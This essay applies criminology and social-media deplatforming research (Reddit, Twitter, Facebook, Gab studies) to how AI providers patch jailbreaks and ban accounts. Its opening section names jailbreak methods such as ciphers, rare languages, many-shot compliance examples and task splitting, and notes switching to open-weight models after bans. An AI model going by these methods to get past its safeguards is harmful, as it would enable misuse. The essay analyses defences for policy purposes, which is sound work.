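# What research on deplatforming and ban evasion predicts about patching AI jailbreaks one at a time

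## Bans, jailbreak patches and how displacement is counted

Companies that offer AI models over the internet forbid some uses, such as writing malware, and enforce these rules largely case by case. When staff discover a trick that gets a model to give forbidden help, engineers change the system to block it, and staff close the account of the customer who used it if they can find them. The case studies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, follow this pattern. In each case, the company disrupted the activity, used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other firms where appropriate.

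When an AI provider blocks one jailbreak and bans one account, it may prevent all the misuse that customer would have gone on to commit, or almost none if the customer opens a new account the same evening, looks up another jailbreak, or switches to a rival's model. Social media platforms have faced this problem for over a decade with deplatforming, which means removing a person, community or site from an online service for breaking its rules or the law. Some of those banned return under a new or borrowed account, which is called ban evasion. Researchers have measured whether the harm on those platforms fell, moved or came back, and their results give some idea of what to expect when AI companies take similar measures.

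### Jailbreaks and the defences against them

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards should block. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds. A user can write the request in a cipher, or in a language that appears rarely in training data. A user can also fill the input with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, or split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces and ask about each in a separate conversation. Each method can produce thousands of inputs. Jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness form a jailbreak family, and one fix can in principle stop them all.

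The most powerful kind is the universal jailbreak. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function, either automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into an input the model answers as it would without restrictions. Someone who has a universal jailbreak doesn't have to start again for each new request, as they would with a narrow one.

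A patch is a change developers make to stop a jailbreak they have found. They can retrain the model itself or update a classifier safeguard, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that does both. One classifier screens each request before it reaches the assistant, and a second, the output classifier, screens the request and reply together. The developer adds jailbreaks to the training data when the output classifier catches them, people post them online, or outsiders submit them for a cash reward. It updates the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours.

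The same hypothetical developer also bans accounts in stages. Repeated suspicious requests bring a temporary suspension. If the requests continue, the developer warns the user and then bans the account. In the worst cases, a human reviewer also reports the user to the authorities. A banned user can still try to open another account, so the developer checks identity at sign-up to make that harder.

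All of these measures assume that the model runs on the provider's computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and run it without the developer's supervision. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall such a model after release, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that its use is harder to monitor. A person banned by a commercial provider can therefore switch to an open-weight model.

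### How much a fix covers

The smallest fix blocks one text or closes the account that sent it, and anyone can get around it by rewording the text or registering again. A broader fix covers a family of jailbreaks or a network of accounts run by the same people. The broadest fix removes the harmful capability itself, so that no wording can bring it out.

Developers tend to end up near the small end because they need specific examples of a failure to train a model against it. Bengio and colleagues explain that this leads to a "cat and mouse" game in which each side responds to the other's last move. One initiative they cite crowdsourced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. How much repair work that implies depends on how many families the attacks belong to. A dozen good patches might deal with most of them if there are a dozen families, but patching will take a very long time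 if there are thousands. The game is also old by the field's standards. Clifford recalls in *Preventing AI Misuse* that users jailbroke GPT-4 within 24 hours of its release, after OpenAI had spent six months on safety work.

Removing a harmful capability from a model would make jailbreaks useless for that one kind of harm. Researchers try to do this with "unlearning", further training that suppresses what a model can do in a narrow field such as biological threats. According to Bengio and colleagues, unlearning can make models substantially safer, but it prevents some legitimate uses of the same knowledge, and researchers have so far struggled to make it robust.

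A dispute in June 2026 illustrates a mid-sized fix and its drawbacks. On June 12 the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models at the time, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning of a possible jailbreak. The order barred foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its first statement Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow, non-universal" and said that the capability it exposed was widely available in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* describes the fix as a newly trained filter that blocks requests of that kind but also rejects harmless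 programming tasks more often. SecurityBrief US reported that, according to Anthropic, no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 had been found and no provider was likely to achieve perfect resistance.

The filter covers a class of requests, so it is much broader than a block on one text, and it also burdens ordinary programmers. It may still have prevented very little misuse. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor, but if it was right that rival models offered the same help, a user whose request was blocked could have gone to one of them.

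### What people do after a block

A person who is blocked can stop or keep trying. Those who keep trying can return to the same service under another account, stay and change method (by using a different jailbreak, for example), or move to another service. Many will do more than one of these.

In Clymer and colleagues' model, every safeguard adds hours to a harmful project, and people give up once the project takes longer than they are willing to spend. To estimate the added hours, the developer pays a red team, a group of testers who try to get past the safeguards. When the system would have banned a tester, the tester keeps the account and the developer adds a time penalty to their score, based on what a separate team needed to get around the identity checks. The developer then compares the total with an estimate of how long people with little expertise would persist.

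Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a project takes 100 hours with an unprotected model and 160 hours with bans and patches in place. The safeguards then stop people who would have spent between 100 and 160 hours on it. People who would have quit sooner would have failed anyway, and those willing to spend more than 160 hours still finish, 60 hours later. However, the method estimates the risk that one assistant adds to whatever risk exists without it, so it does not count users who leave for a competitor's model.

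Criminologists have studied this kind of movement among burglars and street dealers for decades. They call it displacement, which means that harmful activity moves to another place, account, method or tool because the first was blocked. *Defining Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, lists five forms. The table pairs each with a rough equivalent for AI misuse.

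| What changes | In crime | In misuse of an AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place | A dealer moves to another street | A user moves to another provider or an open-weight model |
| Time | A burglar waits until the patrols end | A user waits for a new model version with fresh weaknesses |
| Target | A thief picks shops without cameras | A scammer picks different victims |
| Method | A burglar learns to defeat a new lock | A user finds another jailbreak |
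| Offence | A robber turns to petty theft | A malware author turns to writing scam messages |

Ban evasion does not fit easily into this list. With a new email address or phone number, a banned user can return to the same platform as almost a different person. A burglar has no similar way to return to the same street.

Guerette notes in *Analyzing Crime Displacement & Diffusion* that some lists include a sixth form of displacement, in which a new offender takes the place of one the police removed. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing prefers to call this replacement and count it separately, because displacement means a change that offenders make in order to carry on. The distinction matters for bans. If a provider bans someone who sells jailbroken access and a competitor picks up the customers, the harm continues even though no offender has been displaced.

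Displacement can also be "benign", when the new activity does less damage than the old, as when robbers turn to petty theft, or "malign", when it does more. Sometimes crime instead falls in nearby places that the police never targeted, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. This happens when offenders overestimate how far a crackdown reaches, or decide that the reward no longer justifies the effort. The AI equivalent would be a patch for one jailbreak that happens to stop similar ones, or a ban that deters other customers from misusing the model.

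Displacement is less common than most people assume. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises a review by Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers of 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects. The evaluations included 572 checks for displacement or diffusion (benefits spreading beyond a project's target). Displacement appeared in 26% of these checks and diffusion in 27%. In 13 studies that allowed a fuller calculation, displacement to other places tended to be smaller than the original gain, so the projects still had a net benefit.

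The 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, not the share of crime that moved. Almost half of the 572 checks were for movement to another place, and only 49 were for a change of method, which is the closest equivalent to a new jailbreak. Of those 49, 11 found displacement and 6 found diffusion, which is weak evidence for either. The Center also acknowledges that evaluators miss some displacement, because offenders move to a jurisdiction that shares no data or switch to crimes that victims rarely report. An AI provider always has this problem, because it can't see what people do on a rival's service or on their own hardware.

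The guide is more useful on which offenders move elsewhere. Career criminals and people after money are more likely than opportunists to look for another opportunity, and all of them prefer targets and methods they already know. A casual shoplifter will not cross the city to steal when the local supermarket installs better security. Online, though, reaching another target may take no more effort than opening a browser tab.

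### The remaining harm share

Guerette's slides quote a police officer who knows that offenders will go elsewhere: "as long as it is outside of our jurisdiction, we don't care." An AI company that counts only misuse of its own models also misses what happens elsewhere, whatever its intentions. To find out whether the world is better off, it has to count misuse in the places people moved to as well.

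A simple formula does this. Take all the harm that a group of users did before the block and call it 1. The remaining harm share, R, is the fraction left afterwards, wherever it now happens:

**R = r + m·a·h**

- r is the share of users who stay or return and act as before.
- m is the share who move elsewhere.
- a is how active the movers are in the new place, relative to before.
- h is how much harm each of their acts does there, relative to before.

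Everyone else stops and adds nothing. A user who switches to another jailbreak on the same service and gets the same help counts toward r.

The numbers in this example are invented. After a ban, 15% of users come back under new accounts and carry on as before (r = 0.15). Another 25% move to a different service (m = 0.25), where they are 50% more active because they are angry or have more time (a = 1.5). But the new service has a smaller audience or a weaker model, so each act does only 60% as much harm as before (h = 0.6). The users who moved contribute 0.25 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.225, so R = 0.15 + 0.225 = 0.375, which means harm has fallen by 62.5%.

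The company that imposed the ban would see a much better result, a fall of 85%, because only the 15% remain on its own service.

Displacement would cancel the gain completely if R reached 1, which means the movers would have to contribute 0.85. Since they make up a quarter of the group, a·h would have to reach 0.85 ÷ 0.25 = 3.4. Each mover would have to do 3.4 times as much harm as before, compared with 0.9 times in the example. That is a large increase, so a ban can help even when some of the people it hits become more active. But if the movers doubled their activity and found a tool that made each act twice as harmful, a·h would be 4, R would be 1.15, and the ban would have made matters worse. Both m and a vary widely between real bans.

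The shares r and m should weight each user by the harm they did before. Suppose that 10 users out of 100 do 60% of the harm, and that those 10 return while the other 90 stop. Then r is 0.60 when weighted by harm, compared with 0.10 by headcount. The averages for a and h need similar weighting. The formula also omits replacement, which would add to R, and diffusion of benefits, which would reduce harm among people outside the original group.

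### Why before-and-after counts mislead

Companies most readily publish counts of enforcement, which don't measure how much harm was prevented. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. In January 2026 it reported 1.45 million bans for the second half, and by July it was reporting 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. That almost eightfold rise from one half-year to the next could mean more abuse, more customers, better detection, or a surge in automated sign-ups. The count also includes people who broke the terms of service or connected from unsupported countries, and the company reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the latest period.

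Counting harm before and after a ban is better, but it can still mislead. Platforms usually act when abuse is at a peak, and peaks tend to subside by themselves. The count can also change because a news event passes, or because a service gains or loses users for reasons unrelated to the ban.

Researchers often estimate a ban's effect with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose members of a banned community wrote 1,000 abusive posts a week elsewhere on the site before the ban and 600 after it. Over the same weeks, similar users outside that community went from 1,000 to 800. The first group's posts fell by 400, but 200 of that would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the ban is a fall of 200. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban. Nobody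 can check that directly, so researchers look for support in whether the two groups followed similar trends before the ban.

Displacement can also distort the comparison. If the ban pushes 100 of those weekly posts into the comparison group, that group ends at 900 instead of 800, and the method gives a fall of 300 (400 minus 100). The true net fall is only 100, because the banned community's members write 200 fewer posts than they would have without the ban and the comparison group writes 100 more.

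## Effects measured on the platform that imposed the ban

Most studies of bans follow users on a single platform, because researchers can track the same account there before and after a ban but usually lose sight of it elsewhere. Most of these studies found that abuse on that platform fell, though the size of the drop depends heavily on what the researchers counted. One large study of Twitter found signs that things got worse.

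### Reddit's 2015 bans

Reddit is a discussion site made up of user-run forums called subreddits. In June 2015 it closed r/fatpeoplehate, a forum with over 150,000 subscribers where people posted pictures of overweight strangers for ridicule. In August it closed r/CoonTown, a racist forum with over 20,000 subscribers. Members of both kept their accounts and could keep posting in any other forum.

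In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) tracked everyone who had posted at least five times in either forum that year. They paired each member with a Reddit user whose account was about as old, who posted about as much, and whose comments were rated similarly by other users. To measure hate speech, they used software to find words that were far more common in the two forums than on the rest of Reddit. Human raters then kept only those used mainly to express hate, which left 18 words for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for r/CoonTown.

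| Forum | Members tracked | Members who stopped posting on Reddit | Matched users who stopped | Fall in hate words among those who stayed, relative to matched users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r/fatpeoplehate | 22,211 | 21% | 10% | 91% |
| r/CoonTown | 3,347 | 19% | 16% | 81% |

Members who stayed on Reddit posted about as much as the matched users did. Many of them moved into other subreddits. Chandrasekharan and colleagues identified 1,201 forums where former r/fatpeoplehate members at least doubled their posting, and 275 where former r/CoonTown members did. The use of hate words did not rise significantly in those forums, either among the arrivals or among everyone else. Copycats such as r/fatpeoplehate2 appeared right after the ban, but within a few weeks Reddit had closed them or they had died out. The researchers suspect that the copycats' quick disappearance helped, and that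 moderators elsewhere became stricter for fear that Reddit would close their forums next.

The falls of 91% and 81% are a bit less impressive than they look. The "before" figure covers everything members wrote on Reddit, including their posts in the two forums, so some of the drop came automatically when the forums closed. A word list built from a forum's own slang will also miss hostility expressed in other words. With a longer list that the raters had not filtered, the fall for r/CoonTown was 59%. The vocabulary didn't appear in the places where the members went, which is better evidence that the ban worked.

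### Three influencers removed from Twitter

Twitter, now called X, removes accounts because it has no forums to close. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter* (Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues, 2021) studied Twitter's bans of three men between 2016 and 2018: Alex Jones, a radio host who claimed that the Sandy Hook school shooting was staged; Milo Yiannopoulos, a far-right commentator who incited harassment campaigns; and Owen Benjamin, a comedian who spread antisemitic conspiracy theories. The researchers collected over 49 million tweets from the six months before and the six months after each ban. They used an interrupted time series analysis, which estimates the underlying trend and measures how far the figures jumped from it at the time of the ban.

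Tweets about the three men fell by 92% on average. Deleting any busy account would cause much of that drop, because people can no longer reply to it. Tweets that mentioned Jones's username, for example, fell from about 520 a day to 3. Each ban also followed a burst of bad publicity that would have faded anyway. When Jhaver and colleagues compared the men with three similar commentators whom Twitter had not banned, they found drops of between 64% and 81%.

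The men's ideas were harder to suppress. Of 20 words and hashtags associated with them, 13 became less common relative to trend and 7 became more common. These estimates depend heavily on the statistical model. Use of the hashtag #qanon8chan fell from 159 tweets a day to 58, but this counts as a 90% rise because the model attributes the decline to a longer trend.

The men's supporters tweeted less after the bans, with a median fall of about 13% averaged over the three cases. Their toxicity fell by about 6%, as scored by Google software that estimates how likely a comment is to come across as rude or disrespectful. Jhaver and colleagues compared the supporters only with their own past behaviour, not with a separate group. Of 2,935 Jones supporters, 1,234 posted significantly less and 934 posted significantly more, typically by 73%. The researchers describe the supporters whom the bans spurred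 to post more as a small set, but 934 is almost a third of the group, though some of them would have changed their habits without any ban. Only 87 of Jones's supporters became significantly more toxic, so most of those who posted more did not.

### Reddit's ban of nearly 2,000 forums

In June 2020 Reddit closed nearly 2,000 subreddits for promoting hate. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 16 million comments by 16,828 regular users of the 15 most popular of these subreddits, from seven months before the ban to seven months after it. It found that 15.6% of these users left Reddit, meaning they posted no comments in the seven months after the ban. In 14 of the 15 subreddits, the users who left had been more toxic than those who stayed. Those who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average, but about 5% of users raised their toxicity by more than 70%.

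A follow-up by Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2025), *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, added a comparison group of 16,955 users from three big general forums. Only 1.8% of that group left Reddit over the same period, so the ban probably explains most of the departures. The effect on toxicity shrank to 4.1%. Members of the banned forums wrote 32% fewer comments on the rest of Reddit after the ban, but the comparison group wrote 28% fewer, so the ban probably explains only a small part of that drop.

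The users whose toxicity jumped seem to have done limited damage. According to the follow-up, most of them did not post much more than before or attract much more attention. A 70% rise in toxicity can also start from a very low base.

A 4% improvement is much smaller than the 80–90% that Chandrasekharan and colleagues reported for 2015, but the two teams measured different things. Cima and colleagues compared only what users wrote outside the banned forums, before and after the ban. They also used a general toxicity score, which covers all kinds of rudeness, while the earlier team counted particular slurs. Someone who loses a forum for racist jokes may stop telling them but still swear at strangers about politics. The two results are compatible if a ban mostly removes speech that depended on the forum and barely changes how people behave elsewhere.

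Communities also respond to bans very differently. About 10% of the regulars of r/ChapoTrapHouse, a left-wing forum, left Reddit in 2020, compared with 24% for the pro-Trump r/The_Donald and 32% for r/GenderCritical. *The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026) covers 25 moderation actions between 2015 and 2023, involving 339,125 users, and reports that activity fell after nearly all of them. Among the bans, the steepest falls were in forums linked to buying and selling. In the three months after Reddit closed r/DarkNetMarkets, a forum about online black markets, its users wrote 86% fewer comments on the rest of the site than in the three months before. For r/GunsForSale the fall was 85%. These figures have no comparison group, but users of r/ChapoTrapHouse commented slightly more after its ban, and that gap is too wide for timing to explain. People who came to Reddit to do business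 had little reason to stay once their forum closed, and they may well have taken the business somewhere else.

### Removing the core of a hate organization

*Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) studied six occasions on which Facebook removed the identifiable core of a hate organization, several hundred accounts at a time. It followed 26,359 people from the audiences of those accounts. Thomas and Wahedi worked at Meta, which owns Facebook, so they could see what people viewed as well as what they posted, while outside researchers can usually see only posts. The removals happened on different dates, depending on when investigators had gathered enough evidence, so audiences whose organization was still on Facebook could serve as a comparison group for those that had already lost theirs.

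After the removals, people in these audiences viewed nearly half a piece less hateful content a day, a fall of around 10% from an average of 4.9 pieces. Part of this drop was in content from people whom Facebook hadn't removed. The audiences also produced slightly less hateful content themselves, but they wrote less overall, so the hateful share of what they wrote stayed about the same.

At first, the quarter of the audience that had seen the most content from the removed accounts viewed and produced more hateful content and interacted more with each other. The main data covered 44 days. When Thomas and Wahedi extended the period to 73 days and added comparison groups of similar Facebook users, the effect had reversed, and this group was viewing and producing less hateful content than it would have without the removals. Judged on the first 44 days alone, the removals would have seemed to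 harden the most committed followers.

The researchers' explanation is that removing the leaders all at once leaves nobody to help returning members find each other, and that people on the edge of the audience, who are the likeliest recruits, lose contact altogether. This is plausible, but six removals is a small sample, Facebook used its own classifier to measure hateful content, and Meta doesn't share the individual data that outsiders would need to check the work. The researchers also argue that followers who had found the organization on another platform would have kept posting hate on Facebook, but this doesn't follow, because people can behave differently on different sites.

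### Twitter's removal of 70,000 accounts

Twitter banned President Trump on January 8, 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, and removed about 70,000 other accounts at around the same time. McCabe and colleagues studied these removals in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. According to the Scimex press release, *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*, the circulation of misinformation on Twitter fell afterwards, and platforms may be able to control its spread "partially". Tech Policy Press describes the study as further evidence that removals can reduce online harm, after earlier findings had conflicted.

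The people who had followed the removed accounts also tended to share less misinformation, according to the summary in Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*. Buntain and Snegovaya say the cause is hard to establish because so much else happened in the same weeks. In their own study, they try to address this by pairing Twitter users who had answered a survey before the attack with Reddit accounts that had behaved similarly. The Reddit users were exposed to the same news but not to Twitter's removals.

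Buntain and Snegovaya judged people's politics by the news sites they linked to. On Twitter, liberals and conservatives moved further apart immediately after the removals, then drifted back towards the centre over the following year. The researchers found no such pattern on Reddit. Conservatives were less likely to remain active on Twitter, so it is unclear how much of the drift came from people moderating their views and how much from people leaving.

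Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in a longer study, *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*. They collected over 400 million tweets between February 2020 and December 2022. Twitter started removing vaccine misinformation in December 2020, and in March 2021 it added a "five strikes" rule under which repeat offenders eventually lost their accounts. The researchers sorted users into 25 communities by who retweeted whom. They used earlier data to forecast how each community would have behaved without the new policies, and compared the forecast with what happened.

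Twitter's removals appear to have worked against the accounts they targeted. After January 8, the odds that a vaccine tweet came from the community around Trump's account fell to 86% below the forecast, and they were still 64% below it during the five-strikes period. But in that period, the odds were 3.6 times the forecast for a neighbouring community of right-wing influencers and 2.7 times for right-wing commentators. Vaccine-sceptical communities' combined share of the sampled vaccine tweets grew from roughly 25% before the policies to roughly 60% by the end of 2022. Their tweets also spread further, from about one retweet per 500 followers to one per 200, and the websites they linked to became less reliable.

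These figures are shares, so the sceptics' share can grow because the other side posts less. If health agencies had less to announce once most people were vaccinated, the sceptics' share would have risen even if sceptics tweeted no more than before. Broniatowski and colleagues compared sceptical communities with pro-vaccine ones, but that works only if outside events, such as the vaccine rollout and the Capitol attack, affected both sides equally. They can't be sure of that, so they avoid saying that Twitter's policies caused the growth.

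The researchers do argue that the data are unlikely to reflect a successful policy. For some other event to have hidden its success, that event would have had to start at the right moment, affect only the sceptics, outweigh the policy's benefits and last for almost two years. This is somewhat more plausible than they suggest, because public arguments over vaccine mandates could have had much of that effect. Those arguments could also explain why sceptical accounts talked more about civil liberties, which the researchers tentatively read as a backlash against moderation. Still, the policies clearly didn't prevent sceptics from taking over much of the conversation.

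This does not necessarily contradict the study by McCabe and colleagues, which, as Broniatowski and colleagues note, did not look at several communities separately or at long-term effects. Followers of the removed accounts could have shared less misinformation in early 2021 while other communities gained the audience over the next two years.

### Why an open network might resist removals

Broniatowski and colleagues think Twitter's design is the reason. Anyone on Twitter can retweet anyone else, and recommendations favour accounts that are already popular. When a prominent account disappears, its former readers can come across the same claims through neighbouring accounts, which then gain followers and are recommended more often. In their data, the vaccine-sceptical communities retweeted one another heavily and had close links to the political right, so banned accounts had many such neighbours.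 The researchers call a platform "flexible" if users can easily find new paths to content it has blocked.

If someone follows ten Twitter accounts that all repeat the same rumour, Twitter has to remove all ten before that person stops seeing it. Reddit's structure is closer to a tree, with separate forums branching off from the site. If the rumour circulates in a single forum, closing that forum cuts off all its members at once, at least until somebody opens another. The researchers place Facebook's layered structure between the two.

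The theory fits the broad results, which are good on Reddit, mixed on Facebook and poor on Twitter. But this comparison covers only three platforms and relies on studies of different subjects in different years. The Reddit studies followed former members of the banned forums, while Broniatowski and colleagues looked at everyone who tweeted about vaccines. If they had followed only the targeted accounts, Twitter would look much better, as it does in the work of Jhaver and colleagues. Enforcement differed too, since Reddit quickly closed copycat forums. The theory does suggest checking, before a platform acts, how many other routes to the same material will remain open, which may matter more than the number of accounts it removes.

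### When people move somewhere better

Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, studied r/exredpill, a Reddit forum for people who want to leave the "manosphere", a loose group of anti-feminist movements. Reddit banned two large manosphere forums, r/Braincels in 2019 and r/MGTOW in 2021. The researchers used 48 subreddits with similar kinds of users to estimate how active r/exredpill would have been without the bans. Activity was 88% higher than their estimate after the r/Braincels ban and 65% higher after the r/MGTOW ban.

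Few of the new arrivals seem to have come to r/exredpill to disrupt it. Two of the researchers read 200 of their comments, and 94% contained neither manosphere views nor attacks on the forum. Average toxicity did not rise either. Quarantines, in which Reddit hides a forum from search and warns visitors before they enter, had no clear effect on r/exredpill.

Russo and colleagues estimate that the bans brought r/exredpill only 46 extra users from r/Braincels and 21 from r/MGTOW, out of roughly 50,000 and 120,000 users in their data. They also report that 4.7% of the manosphere forums' regular users posted in r/exredpill, but that figure includes people who would have gone there without a ban. Nobody knows how many of the new arrivals changed their minds for good. For those who did, the move was better than falling silent, but the bans led fewer than one in a thousand users to join r/exredpill,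 so this barely changes the total harm.

### What one platform's data leave out

All of these studies track accounts, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the people behind inactive accounts left Reddit. They found that hate words didn't rise among other users of the forums where members moved, which is some reassurance because any new accounts that members opened there would have counted among those users. But this finding doesn't cover the rest of Reddit, and outside researchers can't see private messages.

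The remaining harm share is R = r + m·a·h. Data from one platform give an estimate of r but not of m·a·h, the harm from people who moved elsewhere. A simple estimate for the 2020 Reddit ban assumes that all the users in the study did equal harm outside the banned forums, and that harm is proportional to toxicity. After the ban, 84.4% of them remained, at 95.9% of their former toxicity, so r is about 0.81. Reddit's own data would show a 19% fall in harm, but the overall fall could be much smaller, depending on the size of m·a·h.

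If everyone who left Reddit stopped posting, the fall across the whole internet would also be 19%. If they all carried on elsewhere as before, R would be 0.81 + 0.156, or about 0.97, a fall of only about 3%. If they became about 22% more harmful elsewhere, there would be no fall at all. The calculation leaves out posts inside the banned forums, which the bans certainly removed from Reddit. But members can rebuild a forum on another site, as some from r/fatpeoplehate did on Voat, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues concluded that the 2015 bans had probably not made the internet as a whole less hateful.

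## What banned users did on other platforms

To measure harm that moves elsewhere, researchers have to recognise the same person on two websites, and most do this by matching usernames. If an account disappears from Reddit and one with the same name appears on another site, they assume one person owns both. This works fairly well because many people who move want their old friends to find them. But it misses anyone who chose a new name, moved to a site the researchers didn't collect data from, or joined a private chat group, and it can't distinguish them from people who gave up. So researchers know more about how movers behaved than about how many there were.

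### How many people moved

In *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023) estimated how many members of two banned Reddit forums moved to Voat, a near copy of Reddit with almost no moderation. The forums were r/fatpeoplehate, banned in 2015, and r/GreatAwakening, banned in 2018. Members of r/GreatAwakening followed QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a cabal of cannibals and paedophiles working against Donald Trump. The researchers counted new users of the matching Voat forums in the six months after each ban, subtracted the number who would have joined at the earlier rate, and treated the rest as arrivals from Reddit.

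By this estimate, 13,342 people moved from r/fatpeoplehate, or 19% of the 70,739 who had posted there in its last six months. For r/GreatAwakening, the figure was 17,855 out of 24,569, or 73%. Many of them also kept using Reddit. The researchers used a smaller group who had kept their usernames (2,030 people from r/fatpeoplehate and 1,341 from r/GreatAwakening) to estimate how many.

| After the ban | r/fatpeoplehate | r/GreatAwakening |
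| --- | --- | --- |
| Stayed on Reddit, did not join Voat | 65% | 17% |
| Used both | 15% | 41% |
| Left Reddit for Voat | 4% | 32% |
| Left Reddit, did not join Voat | 16% | 10% |

Monti and colleagues think commitment explains the difference. Mocking overweight strangers was a pastime for most members of r/fatpeoplehate, while QAnon was part of how its followers saw themselves. QAnon followers also rebuilt more of their old circle. Of the pairs of followers who had commented on the same Reddit posts, 16.7% also commented on the same Voat posts, more than chance would produce. For r/fatpeoplehate the figure was 9.4%, about what chance would produce. When Voat closed in 2020, roughly half of its QAnon users moved to a site called Poal, according to research cited in *No Easy Way Out* (2023), a study of the harassment forum Kiwi Farms.

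The gap between 19% and 73% is probably too wide. Voat was tiny in 2015, but by 2018 it had grown and already had several QAnon forums, so r/GreatAwakening's members had a better place to move to. The estimate also compares everyone who turned up on Voat with only those who had posted on Reddit. r/GreatAwakening had over 71,000 subscribers, and some who had only read it may have started posting after the move. But even if half of its movers had only read the subreddit and none of r/fatpeoplehate's had, its share would be 36%, still almost twice r/fatpeoplehate's 19%.

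Talk about moving is a much worse guide to migration than arrivals are. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, compared activity on Voat in the 90 days before and after several Reddit bans. In the Voat community linked to r/fatpeoplehate, activity jumped from 180 posts and comments to 46,750. Based on a sample labelled by one person, the share that talked about moving from Reddit fell from 3.8% to 0.6%, although the number rose from about 7 to about 260. Only a fifth of what software flagged as talk about moving was really about it, and the software missed 87% of the genuine cases. Ahmed didn't match individual users, so the surge can't show who the new arrivals were.

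### Two communities that built their own websites

Some banned communities move to a new site set up by their own moderators instead of an existing platform like Voat. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) covers two of them. r/Incels was a forum for men who believed that their looks doomed them to loneliness, and its members moved to incels.co when Reddit banned it in November 2017. Members of r/The_Donald moved to thedonald.win in February 2020, after Reddit stopped most of them from posting. The researchers compared each community's last 120 days on Reddit with its first 120 days on the new site.

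When the communities moved, daily posts dropped from their Reddit average by 55% for The_Donald and 73% for Incels. The number of people posting each day fell even further. The number of newcomers, counted as usernames new to the community, fell by over a third for The_Donald and to almost none for Incels. The researchers left out the 15 days on either side of the move, when many old members were registering under new names and would have looked like newcomers.

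Over the whole four months, though, much smaller groups wrote roughly as much on the new sites as the old communities had on Reddit. About 38,500 people posted on thedonald.win, compared with 80,000 on the subreddit, but they wrote 2.67 million posts and comments to the subreddit's 2.95 million, a fall of only 10%. Activity on thedonald.win recovered during the period, mainly after the killing of George Floyd set off protests across the United States. On incels.co, 2,270 people wrote about 411,000 posts and comments, while 18,088 people had written about 358,000 on r/Incels. Gaps in the Reddit data explain some of this. r/Incels had also been growing fast, so it would probably have had far more posts if Reddit had left it open.

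Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured toxicity in posts that mentioned each community's favourite targets, such as Democrats or feminism. The toxic share of these posts rose by 42% when The_Donald moved, then drifted down. It didn't change significantly for Incels. A 42% rise in the toxic share would cancel a 30% fall in posts, because 0.70 × 1.42 is about 1. Posts on The_Donald fell by more than 30% at first, but by much less over the whole period. Its members also mentioned their targets less often, so it's unclear whether the total number of toxic posts went down.

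The study covers one destination for each community, so it would miss, for example, Incels members who went to r/Braincels, which became popular after the ban.

### Banned individuals on Gab and Gettr

Someone who loses a personal account leaves their followers behind, unlike a community that moves together. In *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (2021), Ali, Saeed and colleagues looked for people banned from Twitter or Reddit on Gab, a lightly moderated social network popular with the far right. They took the usernames from 29 million Gab posts, checked which belonged to suspended Twitter or Reddit accounts, and trained software to reject matches that were probably different people. This left about 3,000 former Twitter users and 5,200 former Reddit users.

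The former Twitter users had an average of 7,764 followers on Twitter and 167 on Gab, a fall of 98%. About 60% were slightly less toxic on Gab than on Twitter, but 20% were much more toxic. Former Reddit users became more toxic overall. Both groups posted more often.

The evidence for that last result is weak for Twitter. Twitter's rules stopped researchers from keeping tweets by suspended users, so Ali and colleagues relied on public archives, which gave them about a million tweets, or roughly 200 per account. The average account had posted over 51,000 times. If the researchers counted only archived tweets, they missed most of the earlier activity, and people would appear more active on Gab even if they posted less there. The study also had no comparison group, and some of these people had joined Gab before their ban.

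Gettr, a Twitter lookalike founded in July 2021, allows a better comparison. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) compared 454 verified Gettr users whom Twitter had banned with 1,588 whose Twitter accounts were still open. The researchers linked accounts with the help of the Twitter follower counts that verified users could display on Gettr, and when they checked the links by hand, 95% were correct. On an average day, 53% of the banned users were active on Gettr, compared with 10% of the others.

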